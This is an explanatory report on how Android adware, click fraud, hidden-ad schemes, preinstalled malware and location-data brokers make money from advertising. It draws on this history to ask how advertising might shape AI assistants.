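# Android adware as a model for AI assistants funded by advertising and attention

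## How advertising pays for apps and AI assistants

Adware is software that makes money from abusive or hidden advertising. On Android, Google's operating system for phones, it is typically a free app, such as a torch or a puzzle game, that covers the screen with ads or clicks on them in the background. The same system that pays for legitimate free apps pays the adware's maker for each view or click.

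AI assistants are newer to advertising than Android apps. An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in everyday language, writes answers and increasingly carries out tasks. Subscriptions cover part of the cost of running one, but some assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, now carry ads. Android offers more than fifteen years of evidence about what software makers do when advertisers pay them, which may offer hints about where assistants are heading. How useful that evidence is depends on whether advertising pays for assistants in the same way it pays for apps.

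### From the advertiser to the app maker

*Dissecting Click Fraud Autonomy in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes mobile advertising as having four parties: the advertiser, the ad network, the developer and the user. The ad network takes money from advertisers and pays developers for showing ads or delivering users.

AdMob is Google's ad network for apps. Google's *How AdMob works* explains that developers, who can join for free, mark out spaces in their apps where ads can appear. AdMob runs an auction to fill each space, bills the winning advertiser and pays the developer. Developers do not normally choose the ads, though they can block particular advertisers or categories of ads.

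The clearest figures on how the money is split are for AdSense, Google's equivalent network for websites. According to *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense* (Taylor, 2023), of each dollar an advertiser spends through Google Ads, Google's buying service, Google keeps 15 cents on average, and the website receives 80% of the remaining 85 cents, or 68 cents. Google's *AdSense revenue share* gives the same percentages. An app maker's share may differ.

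*MadDroid* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how in-app ads work on a phone. When a screen with an ad space opens, the app sends a request to the ad network, which returns an image or something similar. If the user taps it, the phone sends another request to a server that the advertiser or another company runs. That server can respond with a web page, a link to an app store, or a file, usually an app for the user to install, that starts downloading at once.

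Each party involved in an in-app ad sees only part of the process. The user sees the ad, unless it is hidden, but not the auction or the price. The developer sees the earnings and can review ads, but may not know what happens after a user taps one. Liu and colleagues ran 40,000 Android apps and found that roughly 6% delivered what they call devious ad content. In one racing game, the cross for closing an ad was part of the picture, so trying to close the ad opened it. Such content can deceive the developer and sometimes the ad network, as well as the user.

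The ad network cannot directly observe a user touching an ad. When someone touches the screen, Android records the time and position in a small data object and passes it to the ad, and the network receives a report of the click. Advertisers pay based on these reports. A developer can write code that builds the same object with made-up values, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the fake click reaches the network in the same format as a real one. Billing advertisers for views, clicks or installs that no real user made is ad fraud. Networks look for suspicious patterns, so fraudsters randomise the timing and position of their clicks or add a false click shortly after a genuine one. Zhu and colleagues found that 157 of 20,000 top-rated apps used such tricks.

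### What the advertiser pays for

Advertisers can pay for several kinds of events. The simplest is a view, priced by the thousand, which Google's *Understanding bidding basics* recommends to advertisers who mainly want many people to see their name. With cost per click, the advertiser pays only when someone clicks, up to a maximum it sets in advance, as Google's *Cost-per-click (CPC)* explains. With pay-per-install, a company pays a fixed sum for each new device its app is installed on. An advertiser can also pay per action, which is often a sale but sometimes something smaller, like an email sign-up.

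The event an advertiser pays for matters because developers earn more by producing more of it. For example, suppose people open a hypothetical torch app 10,000 times a day and see one ad each time. The prices below are also hypothetical, and are set so that the app earns $20 on an ordinary day whichever event the advertiser pays for.

| Paid event | Price | Ordinary day | Cheapest way to earn more |
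|---|---|---|---|
| View | $2 per thousand | 10,000 views | Show more ads per opening |
| Click | 20 cents | 100 clicks | Put the ad where thumbs land by accident |
| Install | $2 | 10 installs | Get the advertised app onto phones, used or not |
| Sale | $20 | 1 sale | Reach people who want the product |

Suppose the developer now shows three ads per opening. Income triples to $60 if the advertiser pays per view, but barely changes if it pays per sale, since few people buy more because a torch app shows them more ads. Or suppose the developer moves the ad next to the off switch and clicks rise from 100 to 300. Income under cost per click also rises to $60, although the extra 200 people only wanted to turn off the light.

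This can happen even when the developer is honest and simply watches the daily figures. The closer the event an advertiser pays for is to what the advertiser wants, the harder it is for a developer to produce that event without benefiting anyone. Even when advertisers pay per sale, a developer can claim credit for a purchase that would have happened anyway, but faking a purchase means spending real money.

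An ad network can pay websites on a different basis from the one it uses to charge advertisers. In 2023 Taylor announced that AdSense would start paying websites per view instead of per click, while many advertisers continued to pay Google for clicks or sales. A website paid per view gains from views that never lead to a click, and the network has to notice when this happens.

### What an app can reach on the phone

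Android runs each app in a sandbox, which isolates it from other apps and most of the phone. An app needs permissions to reach anything outside its sandbox. Google's *Permissions on Android* distinguishes several kinds. The system grants low-risk permissions automatically at installation. For sensitive access, such as to location or the microphone, the user gets a prompt and can refuse. The user controls a few powerful abilities, including drawing over other apps, in separate settings. An app can show relevant ads without declaring any permission, so the prompts are a poor guide to how much advertising it will show.

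Developers usually add advertising to an app with a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code from another company, often an ad network, that shows ads or collects data. An SDK runs inside the app's sandbox. According to Google's *SDK Runtime overview*, it inherits the app's permissions and can access the app's memory and storage, and the developer may not fully know what it does. If a user lets a weather app read the phone's location, the ad SDK inside the app can read it too.

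That arrangement suits fraudsters. In the sample that Zhu and colleagues studied, the share of click fraud whose code was in an ad SDK rather than the app maker's own code rose from 14% in June 2018 to 83% in August 2020. Google designed a remedy, the SDK Runtime, which arrived with Android 14 and gave SDKs a separate compartment with their own limited permissions. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) listed it among several privacy projects that Google was retiring, citing low adoption and industry feedback about their expected value.

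Advertising companies use the advertising ID, a unique code that Google's software supplies, to recognise the same phone across different apps. Google's *Advertising ID* explains that users can reset or delete the code, and that apps receive only a string of zeros after it is deleted. Newer apps must declare a permission to read the code, but an ad SDK may include that declaration, which by default carries over into the finished app even if the developer didn't write it. Google's store rules require apps to use this ID for advertising rather than any other device identifier.

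AppCensus' *Ad IDs Behaving Badly* (2019) shows why the rule is needed. If an app sends a data broker both the advertising ID and the IMEI, a permanent number belonging to the handset, resetting the advertising ID does not separate the user from their old profile. The next transmission carries the new advertising ID with the same IMEI, so the broker adds it to the existing profile.

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) analysed records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. Google's Play store accounted for 87% of all app installs and 67% of installs of unwanted apps, a term that covers both malware and software that is not malicious but harms users' privacy, performance or experience. Only 0.6% of installs from the Play store were unwanted, against 3.2% from alternative stores. Google's screening works, but the Play store handles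 so many installs that it is still the source of most unwanted ones.

Google is now adding identity checks for Android developers. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the checks have applied since 30 September 2026 to installs from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and that the worldwide rollout starts in January 2027. If developers do not verify their identity and register their apps, users cannot install those apps through the normal process, though experienced users can still choose to install them. The checks establish who made an app but not how it earns money.

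Some apps come preinstalled on the phone. Gamba, Rashed and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software*, collected the software from 1,742 device models and found only 9% of the app files in the Play store. Some of the apps came from advertising firms such as ironSource, whose software was on phones from Asus and Wiko. Preinstalled apps often hold privileges unavailable to ordinary apps, and *Assessing Privacy Compliance of Android Third-Party SDKs* (2024) adds that an SDK inside such an app can quietly use them. Kotzias and colleagues note that users can disable apps in the system's protected area but cannot uninstall them without rooting the phone.

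### Adware, spyware and malware

An ordinary ad-funded app may be irritating, but it shows its ads in plain view and charges advertisers for views and clicks by real people. Adware abuses advertising by hiding ads, making them hard to escape or using them deceptively. Spyware takes data about the user without adequate notice or consent. Malware is the broad term for software that intentionally causes harm, such as a program that steals banking passwords or locks the phone for ransom.

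Security firms disagree on what counts as malware. Kotzias and colleagues class adware as a "potentially unwanted program" rather than malware, and observe that some firms count spyware as malware while others do not. Google's *Malware* policy treats spyware as malware, even when an SDK does the spying, but has no category for adware; Google tracks "mobile unwanted software" separately. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) lists both adware and ransomware as potentially harmful applications.

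Estimates of how common adware is depend on who defines it and how. Kotzias and colleagues treated an app as unwanted if enough antivirus products flagged it. Depending on how many flags they required, between 10% and 24% of the same set of devices had encountered at least one unwanted app.

### Who pays and who bears the cost

Economists have long studied the conflict of interest that arises when an agent serves one person but takes money from another. The standard example is a financial adviser who earns commission from investment funds. The client wants the best fund, but the adviser earns most from the one with the highest commission. The advice need not be bad, since an adviser whose clients leave earns nothing. But this only protects clients if they can tell good advice from bad and can switch advisers. The maker of a torch app funded by advertising is in the same position as the adviser,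 because it serves users but earns its money from advertisers.

Advertising in apps can also create what economists call an externality, a harm to people who are not party to a deal. For example, a factory and its customers agree on a price, but the neighbours breathe the smoke. When an advertiser, a network and a developer agree on the price of a view, none of them compensates the user for the drained battery or lost time. The developer therefore has reason to show more ads than it would if it had to cover those losses. Users can limit the damage somewhat by deleting the app, unless it came preinstalled and cannot be removed. Advertisers who pay for fake clicks also lose money, but they are party to the deal and can refuse to pay or take their budget elsewhere.

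### Ads in an AI assistant

An assistant's operator is the company that runs it and collects its revenue. Outside developers are the people who build apps, browser extensions and tools that work with the assistant, whether they are employed by a large firm or work alone.

An operator can place an ad beside an answer, in a separate labeled box, much as search engines do. It can also put the ad inside the answer, so that the text recommends a sponsor's product. In either place, it can choose the ad based on what the user has said in the conversation. Someone who asks how to get a newborn to sleep might see a boxed ad for blackout blinds under the advice, or might read a sentence in the advice that names a brand of blinds.

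The sponsored sentence changes the assistant's answer, while the box, at least in principle, does not. An assistant can do more harm this way than a torch app can, because people go to it for judgement and often cannot check what it tells them. However, the operator of a well-known assistant has far more to lose than the anonymous maker of a torch app. Do the payments that made adware worth writing also influence AI assistants, and if so, do they influence the operator or the outside developers who build around the assistant?

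## What Android adware earns, and who pays

Adware makers do not publish financial accounts, but in 2016 researchers at the Israeli security company Check Point had access for five months to the workings of Yingmob, the Chinese group behind the Android malware HummingBad. They learned how many ads, clicks and installs the malware produced each day and how much Yingmob earned from them.

### HummingBad's daily income

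According to Check Point's *From HummingBad to Worse*, Yingmob had 25 employees in four teams and worked alongside a legitimate advertising analytics company, whose technology it shared. HummingBad gave the group full control of infected phones, which it used to show ads, generate clicks and install other apps.

iTnews' *Chinese ad firm is behind HummingBad Android malware* reports the volumes and prices. Each day the malware displayed more than 20 million ads and produced about 2.5 million clicks, for which Yingmob earned an average of $0.00125 each. It also installed about 50,000 apps a day for $7,500, which works out at 15 cents an install.

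| Paid event | Number per day | Price | Income per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 2,500,000 | $0.00125 | $3,125 |
| Install | 50,000 | $0.15 | $7,500 |
| Total | | | $10,625 |

That is a little more than Check Point's round figure of $300,000 a month. Clicks were plentiful, but an install earned 120 times as much as a click, and installs brought in 70% of the money.

Advertisers paid for clicks and installs and probably got very little in return. One ad in eight led to a click, a rate that iTnews calls unusually high, and someone who never chose an app is unlikely to become its customer. The phones' owners had apps they hadn't asked for, and a stranger had complete control of their devices. Check Point's head of incident response said the same software could easily steal data or spy on people (Hackett, 2016, *Millions of Android Devices Were Infected by a Chinese Advertising Firm*).

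About 10 million phones ran Yingmob's malicious apps. Its revenue of $10,625 a day came to roughly a tenth of a cent per phone per day, or 39 cents a year.

The security news site The Hacker News wrote that HummingBad had infected 85 million phones, and even Check Point's download page for its research says that Yingmob "controls 85 million devices". Hackett explains that 85 million phones had at least one of Yingmob's roughly 200 apps, but only 50 of those apps were malicious. Check Point feared that a simple update could turn the others into malware too, so 85 million is better read as the number of phones Yingmob might have reached with malware. Dividing Yingmob's income by that number would lower the estimate to about an eightieth of a cent per phone per day.

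### Why thin margins reward scale and concealment

Each phone earns a tenth of a cent a day, so adware is worthwhile only when it runs on millions of them. Writing the malware costs about the same whether it infects 100,000 phones or 10 million. Yingmob took in about $12,000 a month per employee, before expenses, from 10 million phones, and would have taken in only $120 from 100,000.

Income also depends on how long the app stays on a phone. If the owner removes HummingBad after a week, that phone has earned less than a cent. If an adware maker tripled its income from a phone by showing three times as many ads, but the annoyed owner removed the app after a month instead of a year, the phone would earn about 10 cents in total rather than 39. HummingBad's averages fit the approach of showing fewer ads. Across 10 million phones, it averaged two ads per phone per day, one click every four days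 and one install every 200 days, although some phones were presumably much busier than others.

Adware makers also have to deceive the companies that pay them. An ad network that recognises a batch of clicks as fake can refuse to pay for it, and with margins this small a scheme can't survive many refusals. The adware therefore has to make its activity look like a person using the phone, while the phone's owner notices as little as possible. The largest recent schemes show ads where nobody can see them, which helps avoid annoying the owner and being noticed.

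### How unwanted apps reach phones

HummingBad made most of its money from installing other people's apps. Some adware makers instead pay someone to put their own app on people's devices, then earn the money back from ads. This form of pay-per-install was common on Windows, where commercial services delivered an estimated quarter or more of potentially unwanted programs. On Android, Kotzias and colleagues estimate that pay-per-install accounted for at most about 4% of unwanted installs.

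In Kotzias and colleagues' 2019 records, about two-thirds of unwanted installs came from the Play store. Another 10.4% came from alternative stores and 6% from preinstalled software. The researchers attribute the preinstalled share to phone makers and mobile operators earning advertising money from the devices they sell. A further 4.8% came from backups, which can copy an unwanted app onto its owner's next phone.

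The commercial pay-per-install services that Kotzias and colleagues could identify delivered 0.2% of all installs but only 0.1% of unwanted ones, so their installs were less likely than average to be unwanted. The researchers suggest that these services had become better than their Windows counterparts at turning away abusive advertisers.

The 4% figure measures how unwanted apps arrive, and leaves out what adware earns by installing harmless apps. The sample also had relatively few phones in China, where Google's store is restricted and other channels matter more. But it is still by far the largest body of evidence on the question, and it suggests that anyone trying to keep adware off Android phones should worry more about app stores than about factories.

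Much of the unwanted software in the same records appears to earn money from advertising. Of the 20 most widespread families of unwanted apps, 11 were adware, ad SDKs or a tool for making ad-funded apps. One adware family, HiddAd, was on 225,000 devices, while all the ransomware Kotzias and colleagues identified was on 31,000 and all the banking trojans on 30,000. The true number for banking trojans is probably higher, because antivirus products often fail to label them by name. Some of the ad SDKs only showed ads inside apps. Others, such as Airpush, put ads in the notification bar or added shortcuts to the home screen.

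Unwanted code can also reach an app through its advertising partners. Necro, which installs further malware, was the most widespread malware family, found on 680,000 devices. One of the apps that carried it was CamScanner, a popular document scanner. CamScanner's developers said it came in with another company's advertising SDK.

### Paying people to install apps

Some developers pay people to install their apps. *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (Farooqi, Feal and colleagues, 2020) describes how these payments work. A developer posts an offer, such as a reward for installing an app and registering, with a platform that specialises in these deals. The platform lists the offer inside other apps, whose users can complete it for cash, gift cards or game points. Once a tracking company confirms that a user has done the task, the platform and the app that displayed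 the offer each keep part of the developer's payment, and the user gets the rest.

An install bought this way cost about 6 cents on average, compared with $1.22 for one bought through ordinary advertising, so there was little money to share. One tracking company charged 3 cents per user just to confirm that the user had completed the task.

To find out what the money buys, Farooqi and colleagues published a simple app for recording voice memos and ordered 500 installs from each of three platforms. They received 1,679, and the app's public install count on the Play store went from zero to over 1,000. Fewer than half of these users pressed the record button, the app's only function, and seven pressed it a day after installing the app. The researchers' server received no data from 45% of the installs from RankApp, the cheapest-looking platform, probably because nobody had opened the app.

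Over three months the researchers also followed offers for 922 apps. More than half required users to do more than install the app, such as reach level 10 of a game or make a $4.99 purchase. Tasks like these inflate an app's engagement, meaning how often and how long people use it. Apps with paid-install offers appeared in the Play store's top charts up to twice as often as ordinary apps, and their developers raised investment up to twice as often. This is only a correlation, and developers looking for investors may be more likely to spend on promotion in the first place. Developers could also profit more quickly by paying users to spend time in an app and charging advertisers for the ads those users saw. More than 60% of the apps with such tasks in their offers contained five or more ad SDKs.

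In a paid install, the developer pays, and the user agrees to install the app in return for a reward. This hurts advertisers, investors who believe the install figures, and rival developers whose apps fall in the charts. Google allowed paid-install offers as long as developers did not use them to manipulate install counts or rankings, while Apple banned them.

These prices may also help explain why so little Android adware arrives through pay-per-install. At HummingBad's rate, a phone would take about eight weeks to earn back 6 cents, and more than three years to earn back $1.22. The comparison is rough because the prices and earnings come from different years. Still, an adware maker that can get onto phones for free, through a store listing or a malicious website, has a large advantage over one that has to pay for each install.

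### Ads that nobody sees

HUMAN Security's *HUMAN Disrupts Sophisticated Mobile App Fraud Scheme SlopAds* (2025) describes a scheme involving 224 apps, which people downloaded more than 38 million times from the Play store before Google removed them. The apps used invisible browser windows to visit the fraudsters' own game and news websites. Abel, Kaye and colleagues (2025), in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, explain that the sites showed ads frequently and that the apps clicked on them. Advertisers paid for the views and clicks, and the money went to the websites, which would have looked to an advertiser like any other sites with a lot of traffic.

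At its peak, SlopAds produced 2.3 billion bid requests a day. A bid request offers an ad space to potential buyers, and many never lead to a paid ad. HUMAN Security, which reported the figure, sells protection against ad fraud and so has a commercial interest in large numbers. Even so, 2.3 billion is about 60 requests a day for every download, while HummingBad averaged two ads a day per phone. Hidden windows let the fraudsters generate far more ad traffic from each phone without its owner seeing any ads.

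HUMAN Security does not say how much SlopAds earned. For illustration, if one request in a hundred led to a paid view at $1 per thousand views, SlopAds would have brought in $23,000 on its busiest day.

In May 2026 the company announced another scheme, Trapdoor, in which the fraudsters were also advertisers. Abel, Joye and colleagues, in a second *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, describe how it worked:

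1. A user downloads an apparently useful app, such as a PDF reader.
2. The user then sees ads claiming that the app is out of date. Tapping one leads to a second app from the same fraudsters.
3. The second app loads the fraudsters' own websites in hidden windows, where it requests ads and clicks on them.
4. The income can pay for more of the misleading ads in step 2.

HUMAN Security's *HUMAN’s Satori Researchers Identify and Disrupt Multi-Layered Ad Fraud and Malvertising Scheme* (2026) counts 455 apps and 24 million downloads in the Trapdoor scheme. It gives a peak of 480 million bid requests a day, while Abel and colleagues give 659 million, a difference of more than a third between the company's own measurements. Advertisers other than the fraudsters paid for the fake views and clicks. Users lost more than in a scheme that only hides ads, because the fraudsters tricked them into installing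 something. An ad network that takes a share of what advertisers spend could earn twice from such a scheme, once on the ads the fraudsters buy and again on the views they sell.

Some campaigns use many apps rather than relying on a few popular ones. In October, McAfee (2026) identified more than 1,900 adware apps in one campaign, on over 500,000 devices. These counts don't show whether advertisers were paying for views, clicks or installs. At HummingBad's rate, half a million phones would earn about $530 a day. If the apps showed ads more aggressively, they could earn much more, but with greater harm to the people using the phones.

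### Devices that arrive with the software on them

An adware maker that gets its software onto phones in the factory doesn't need to attract users or pay for installs. *Thousands of cheap Android phones shipped with ad-fraud malware* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Midnight Mimosa, a campaign that the security company Bitdefender found on phones in more than 150 countries. Many of the phones were unbranded or counterfeit, including imitations of Samsung Galaxy phones and iPhones.

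The preinstalled malware secretly installs other apps, disguised as weather apps, note-taking apps and similar tools. Bitdefender found at least 32 of them. They load real ads from legitimate advertising services but can display them in invisible windows, and some parts of the software can click on ads automatically. Advertisers pay for these views and clicks. The owner has bought a phone with malware that can't be uninstalled and that can add or remove apps without permission. Bitdefender also found the same ad-fraud code in 13 apps on the Play store, though these did provide the functions they promised.

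Bitdefender's researchers suggest that a seller can make money back on very cheap phones by loading them with "software that earns afterwards". But one of the phones they examined cost about $180, and at HummingBad's rate it would earn less than 40 cents a year. Hidden ads may now earn far more per phone than HummingBad did, which is plausible given the volume of SlopAds' requests. It is also possible that whoever added the malware kept the money and the buyer never got a discount. Bitdefender has not established who added it, and says it could have been the manufacturer, a firmware company, a logistics firm or another intermediary.

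Videostrong is a Chinese company that makes Android TV boxes. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong deliberately built a backdoor (a hidden means of controlling a device) into its products for financial gain. The backdoor affected more than 1.3 million boxes. Videostrong sold criminal groups access to the boxes and loaded the groups' software onto them.

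Some of that software faked ad views. According to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026), most of it made money from the owner's internet connection, for example by turning the box into a residential proxy. A residential proxy lets a paying customer send internet traffic through someone else's home, so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. So advertisers paid for the faked views, proxy customers paid for the connections, and the criminals who ran the software paid Videostrong for the boxes.

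TV box owners were harmed most. They cannot remove the backdoor themselves, and strangers' traffic passed through their home networks. Google also saw Videostrong's operators take live screenshots and copy account details. Advertisers' losses are less clear. Rijo (2026), in *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes*, points out that advertisers may have paid for ads nobody saw, but that Google names no advertiser or ad network that paid for the traffic. Rijo also notes that Google's report includes no response from Videostrong.

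Check Point had warned of this in 2016, saying that groups like Yingmob could start selling access to the devices they controlled to the highest bidder. This is an obvious step for the maker of such software, because once it controls a device it can sell more than fake clicks, which earn only an eighth of a cent each.

Legitimate companies also value a place on the phone before its owner first switches it on. Unity, a company best known for its games software, owns Aura, an advertising platform that phone makers and mobile operators build into the devices they sell. Unity's *Be the first app on device with Aura* says that Aura has been part of more than 2 billion devices, and that in July 2024 it produced over 4 million app installs a day. That is 80 times HummingBad's daily installs. Unity sells companies the chance to promote their apps to people who are setting up a new phone.

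Antipov (2026), in *Вы не устанавливали, а удалить не можете* (roughly, "You didn't install it, and you can't delete it"), reports that owners complain of unwanted apps appearing on their own. One version of Aura's software, which Samsung phones carry under the name AppCloud, requests permission to install and remove apps and to download files without a notification. Nobody has shown that Aura fakes anything, and the phones, apps and people are real. If the complaints are accurate, the advertiser gets the install it wanted, and the owner loses storage space and the time it takes to remove the app.

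### When advertisers lose and when users lose

Adware schemes differ in whom they harm. Some cheat advertisers and barely affect users, while others harm users to deliver roughly what the advertiser paid for.

| What the payer buys | What the payer gets | What the device's owner bears |
|---|---|---|
| A view of an ad that covers the screen | A real view, by someone annoyed | Interruption |
| A view or click in a hidden window | Nothing | Battery and data use, usually unnoticed |
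| An install the owner did not choose | An app on a real phone, perhaps never opened | An unwanted app |
| An install by someone paid to do it | A higher install count and little real use | Very little, since the owner agreed |
| Use of a home internet connection | What it paid for | Strangers' traffic, and possibly blame for it |

Hidden ads are the clearest case of adware harming advertisers. A phone that runs SlopAds in the background may feel a bit slower, but its owner could use it for months without knowing, while the advertiser has paid for a view that did not happen. Honest app makers lose too, because money spent on fake views is not available for ads in their apps.

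Ads that cover the screen harm the phone's owner every time, but real people see them, and a few of those people may buy something. An advertiser that looks only at its sales has little reason to object, and may not know which apps carried its ads.

Who bears the loss affects who is likely to act on each problem. Companies that lose money to fake views have a reason to spend money on catching them, and HUMAN Security's business is selling them the means to do so. A phone owner who sees too many ads loses time and patience, but nobody will pay a security firm to recover those. Ad networks have a reason to stop fake clicks, which hurt the advertisers they depend on, but they would lose income by stopping real but obnoxious ads. When advertisers and users both lose, as when HummingBad installed apps nobody wanted, advertisers' efforts to protect themselves also give users some protection. When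 only users lose, protection has to come from somewhere else, such as a store's rules or the user's willingness to delete the app.

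## How app makers are paid for users' data

App makers can also earn money from data about their users. An advertiser may pay more for an ad when it knows something about the person who will see it, and some companies pay developers for the data itself, typically a sum for each active user. In AdExchanger's *Placed Pays Mobile Developers For Location Data*, the chief executive of Placed, an early buyer of location data, pointed out that its payments came on top of advertising income, so apps could "double dip".

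### What advertisers pay to know the user

A restaurant will probably bid more to show an ad to someone two streets away than to someone it knows nothing about. To attract higher bids, an ad network has to tell bidders something about the user. Gibson, Frost and colleagues (2022) add in *Analyzing the Monetization Ecosystem of Stalkerware* that people may be more likely to respond to targeted ads, which also raises the developer's income.

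Advertising companies try to persuade developers to share users' location by telling them it can raise revenue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, collected examples from the companies' technical guides in *Developers Beware Ad Libraries Betray Your Users Location Privacy* (2026). InMobi, whose advertising SDK is the tenth most popular on Android, tells developers that ad views with location data "typically yield higher revenue". It also recommends asking users for precise location to improve ad targeting, though some apps may not need it for anything else.

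It is harder to establish how much more targeted ads earn. PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails* cites a finding by the UK's competition authority that publishers earned about 30% less when they used the tools in Privacy Sandbox, Google's attempt to support advertising with less tracking. On that basis, an ad that brings in 70 cents with Privacy Sandbox would bring in a dollar with the methods it was meant to replace, or about 43% more. But Privacy Sandbox also allowed some targeting, so the gap between targeted and untargeted ads could be wider, and the premium in Android apps may be different.

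In an ad auction, the ad network can send details about a user to thousands of potential bidders, including data brokers (companies that buy and resell information about people). EFF explains that brokers have joined these auctions partly to collect those details. The app's developer earns nothing extra when they do. A 2025 hack of the broker Gravy Analytics revealed thousands of apps as possible sources of its data, and many of their developers told journalists they had no relationship with the company.

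### How an SDK gets a user's location

Suppose a weather app contains an ad SDK that collects location by default. The data leaves the phone as follows:

1. The user opens the app, and Android asks whether the app may use the phone's location.
2. The user agrees, in order to get a local forecast.
3. The SDK checks which permissions the app has, finds that it can read the location, and does so.
4. The SDK sends the coordinates to the advertising company along with a request for an ad.
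5. The company auctions the ad space and can pass the coordinates on to the bidders.

Because the SDK shares the app's permissions, the user cannot give the weather app their location while withholding it from the advertising company. A precise location is accurate to within about 50 metres, and sometimes to within 3 metres. An approximate location places the phone within an area of about 3 square kilometres. If the user refuses both, the SDK can still roughly estimate the location from the phone's internet address.

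EFF reviewed the documentation of dozens of ad SDKs and highlighted four, from InMobi, BidMachine, Verve and Huawei, that collect location by default once the app has permission. Many others collect it only if the developer turns the feature on. Huawei's installation guide recommends that developers ask for location permission to increase revenue, but Huawei explains how to turn off the collection only in the last section of a separate compliance guide.

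BidMachine's documentation said that it did not collect precise location. EFF ran two apps containing BidMachine's SDK on a test phone and intercepted their traffic. Both apps, a QR code scanner with more than 50 million downloads and a speedometer with more than 10 million, sent BidMachine precise coordinates. BidMachine corrected its documentation after EFF contacted it, but did not change the default. Verve rounds the coordinates before sending them, which EFF could confirm because Verve publishes its code.

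An SDK can collect more than location. *Free for All! Assessing User Data Exposure to Advertising Libraries on Android* identifies at least four channels for collecting data, including Android functions that reveal the names of other apps on the phone. The name of a dating app or a prayer app can reveal a lot about the phone's owner. Google has since retired its SDK Runtime, a separate compartment for SDKs that would have narrowed these channels. Its proposed default permissions let an SDK use the internet and request the advertising ID, but not read the phone's location.

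### What early studies of ad libraries found

Researchers began measuring ad SDKs, which they usually called "ad libraries", early in Android's history. Grace and colleagues collected 100,000 free apps between March and May 2011 and identified 100 ad libraries; 52.1% of the apps contained at least one. *A Measurement Study of Tracking in Paid Mobile Applications* (Seneviratne, Kolamunna and Seneviratne, 2015) recounts that some of these libraries gathered call logs, account information and phone numbers. An app doesn't need a call log to display an ad, and the log reveals whom the user knows.

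*Longitudinal Analysis of Android Ad Library Permissions* (Book, Pridgen and Wallach, 2013) examined whether ad libraries were becoming more intrusive. The researchers identified 68 ad libraries in the code of 114,000 popular free apps from the Play store. They dated each version of a library by the oldest app that contained it. For Google's AdMob, where they could check, these dates were on average 18 days earlier than the official release dates. The researchers then searched each version for commands that require a permission.

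The average advertising library could use 3.3 permissions. MobClix could use 15, including those for the camera and the user's contacts. Over about two and a half years, libraries became able to use more permissions, especially the one that gives access to a phone's permanent identifier. At the time, users had to accept every permission an app requested or go without the app. The study measured what the code could do, so some libraries may never have used all the permissions they could.

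Location was the exception. Over time, fewer libraries could use it, and Google removed the location code from AdMob in 2012. Book and colleagues suggested several possible reasons, including that location was worth less than companies had expected, or that privacy concerns had led developers to prefer libraries without it. Brokers later paid for location data, which is evidence against the first explanation.

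Seneviratne and colleagues examined the 22 most common tracking libraries in popular apps, including analytics tools and ad libraries. Seventeen accessed an identifier that could distinguish one phone from another, and eight accessed location. Most did not access contacts, text messages or browsing history.

### X-Mode's payments for location

X-Mode, a US data broker later renamed Outlogic, paid developers directly. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of X-Mode Social, Inc*, X-Mode promised developers "passive revenue" for each device whose owner allowed its software development kit (SDK) to collect location. More than 300 apps included the SDK, which sent X-Mode the phone's coordinates and the time. X-Mode sold this data linked to the phone's advertising ID. Including data from other brokers, X-Mode took in over 10 billion location points a day.

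Cox (2020), in *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps*, reports that, according to X-Mode's website, an app with 50,000 daily users in the US would earn its developer $1,500 a month. That is 3 cents per daily user per month, which is almost exactly what HummingBad earned from each phone it took over. Although the two figures come from different years and countries, it seems a developer could earn about as much per phone as a malware gang just by adding an SDK and asking users for permission.

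The Markup's *Gay/Bi Dating App, Muslim Prayer Apps Sold Data on People's Location* (2022) describes a sample of the data X-Mode bought in 2018 and 2019. The sample, provided by a former employee, came from 107 apps and more than 20,000 advertising IDs. Anuj Saluja, who made one of the apps, the stock-trading simulator Stock Trainer, received $800 to $1,000 a month, about a quarter of the app's revenue. X-Mode also offered the gay dating app Scruff at least $100,000 a year, but Scruff's chief executive ignored the emails.

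X-Mode had hundreds of customers, in industries from property to finance. The US Air Force paid it $283,125 in 2019 and $140,000 in 2020. At the rate Cox found, the 2019 payment alone would have paid for a year of data from almost 800,000 daily users. X-Mode could also sell the same data to many customers, whereas a developer can sell each ad space only once.

Another customer, a clinical research company, licensed lists of phones whose owners had visited certain medical specialists and a pharmacy around Columbus, Ohio. The FTC warned that X-Mode's buyers could trace a phone from a reproductive health clinic to a family home. It also alleged that from 2018 to 2020 X-Mode sold data about Android users who had opted out of personalised ads. The FTC settled the case with an order, finalised in April 2024, that prohibits X-Mode and Outlogic from selling or sharing sensitive location data (FTC,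 2024).

Accounts differ on how most of the data reached X-Mode. The FTC's complaint describes the SDK as the main route, but two former employees told The Markup that more data came directly from app makers' servers. Outside researchers can't detect those transfers by testing a phone. A developer who sends data this way also can't claim that an SDK took it without their knowledge.

### Measurement Systems and its unknown customers

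Measurement Systems, a Panamanian company, offered developers $100 to $10,000 or more a month, depending on how many active users they had. Apps with the company's SDK reached at least 60 million devices, according to PUKmedia's *Apps with hidden data-harvesting software are banned by Google* (2022), which carries reporting by The Wall Street Journal. AppCensus' *The Curious Case of Coulus Coelib* reports that the company claimed to have paid developers over $2 million in total. If both figures are about right, it paid roughly 3 cents per device in all.

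AppCensus noticed the SDK when an app that turns a phone into a computer mouse sent the address of the researchers' router to an unfamiliar server. Android normally protects router addresses because they can reveal where a phone is, and this app did not have permission to read location. The SDK read the address from a list that older versions of Android did not protect. It also broadcast a message across the home network, and the router replied with its details.

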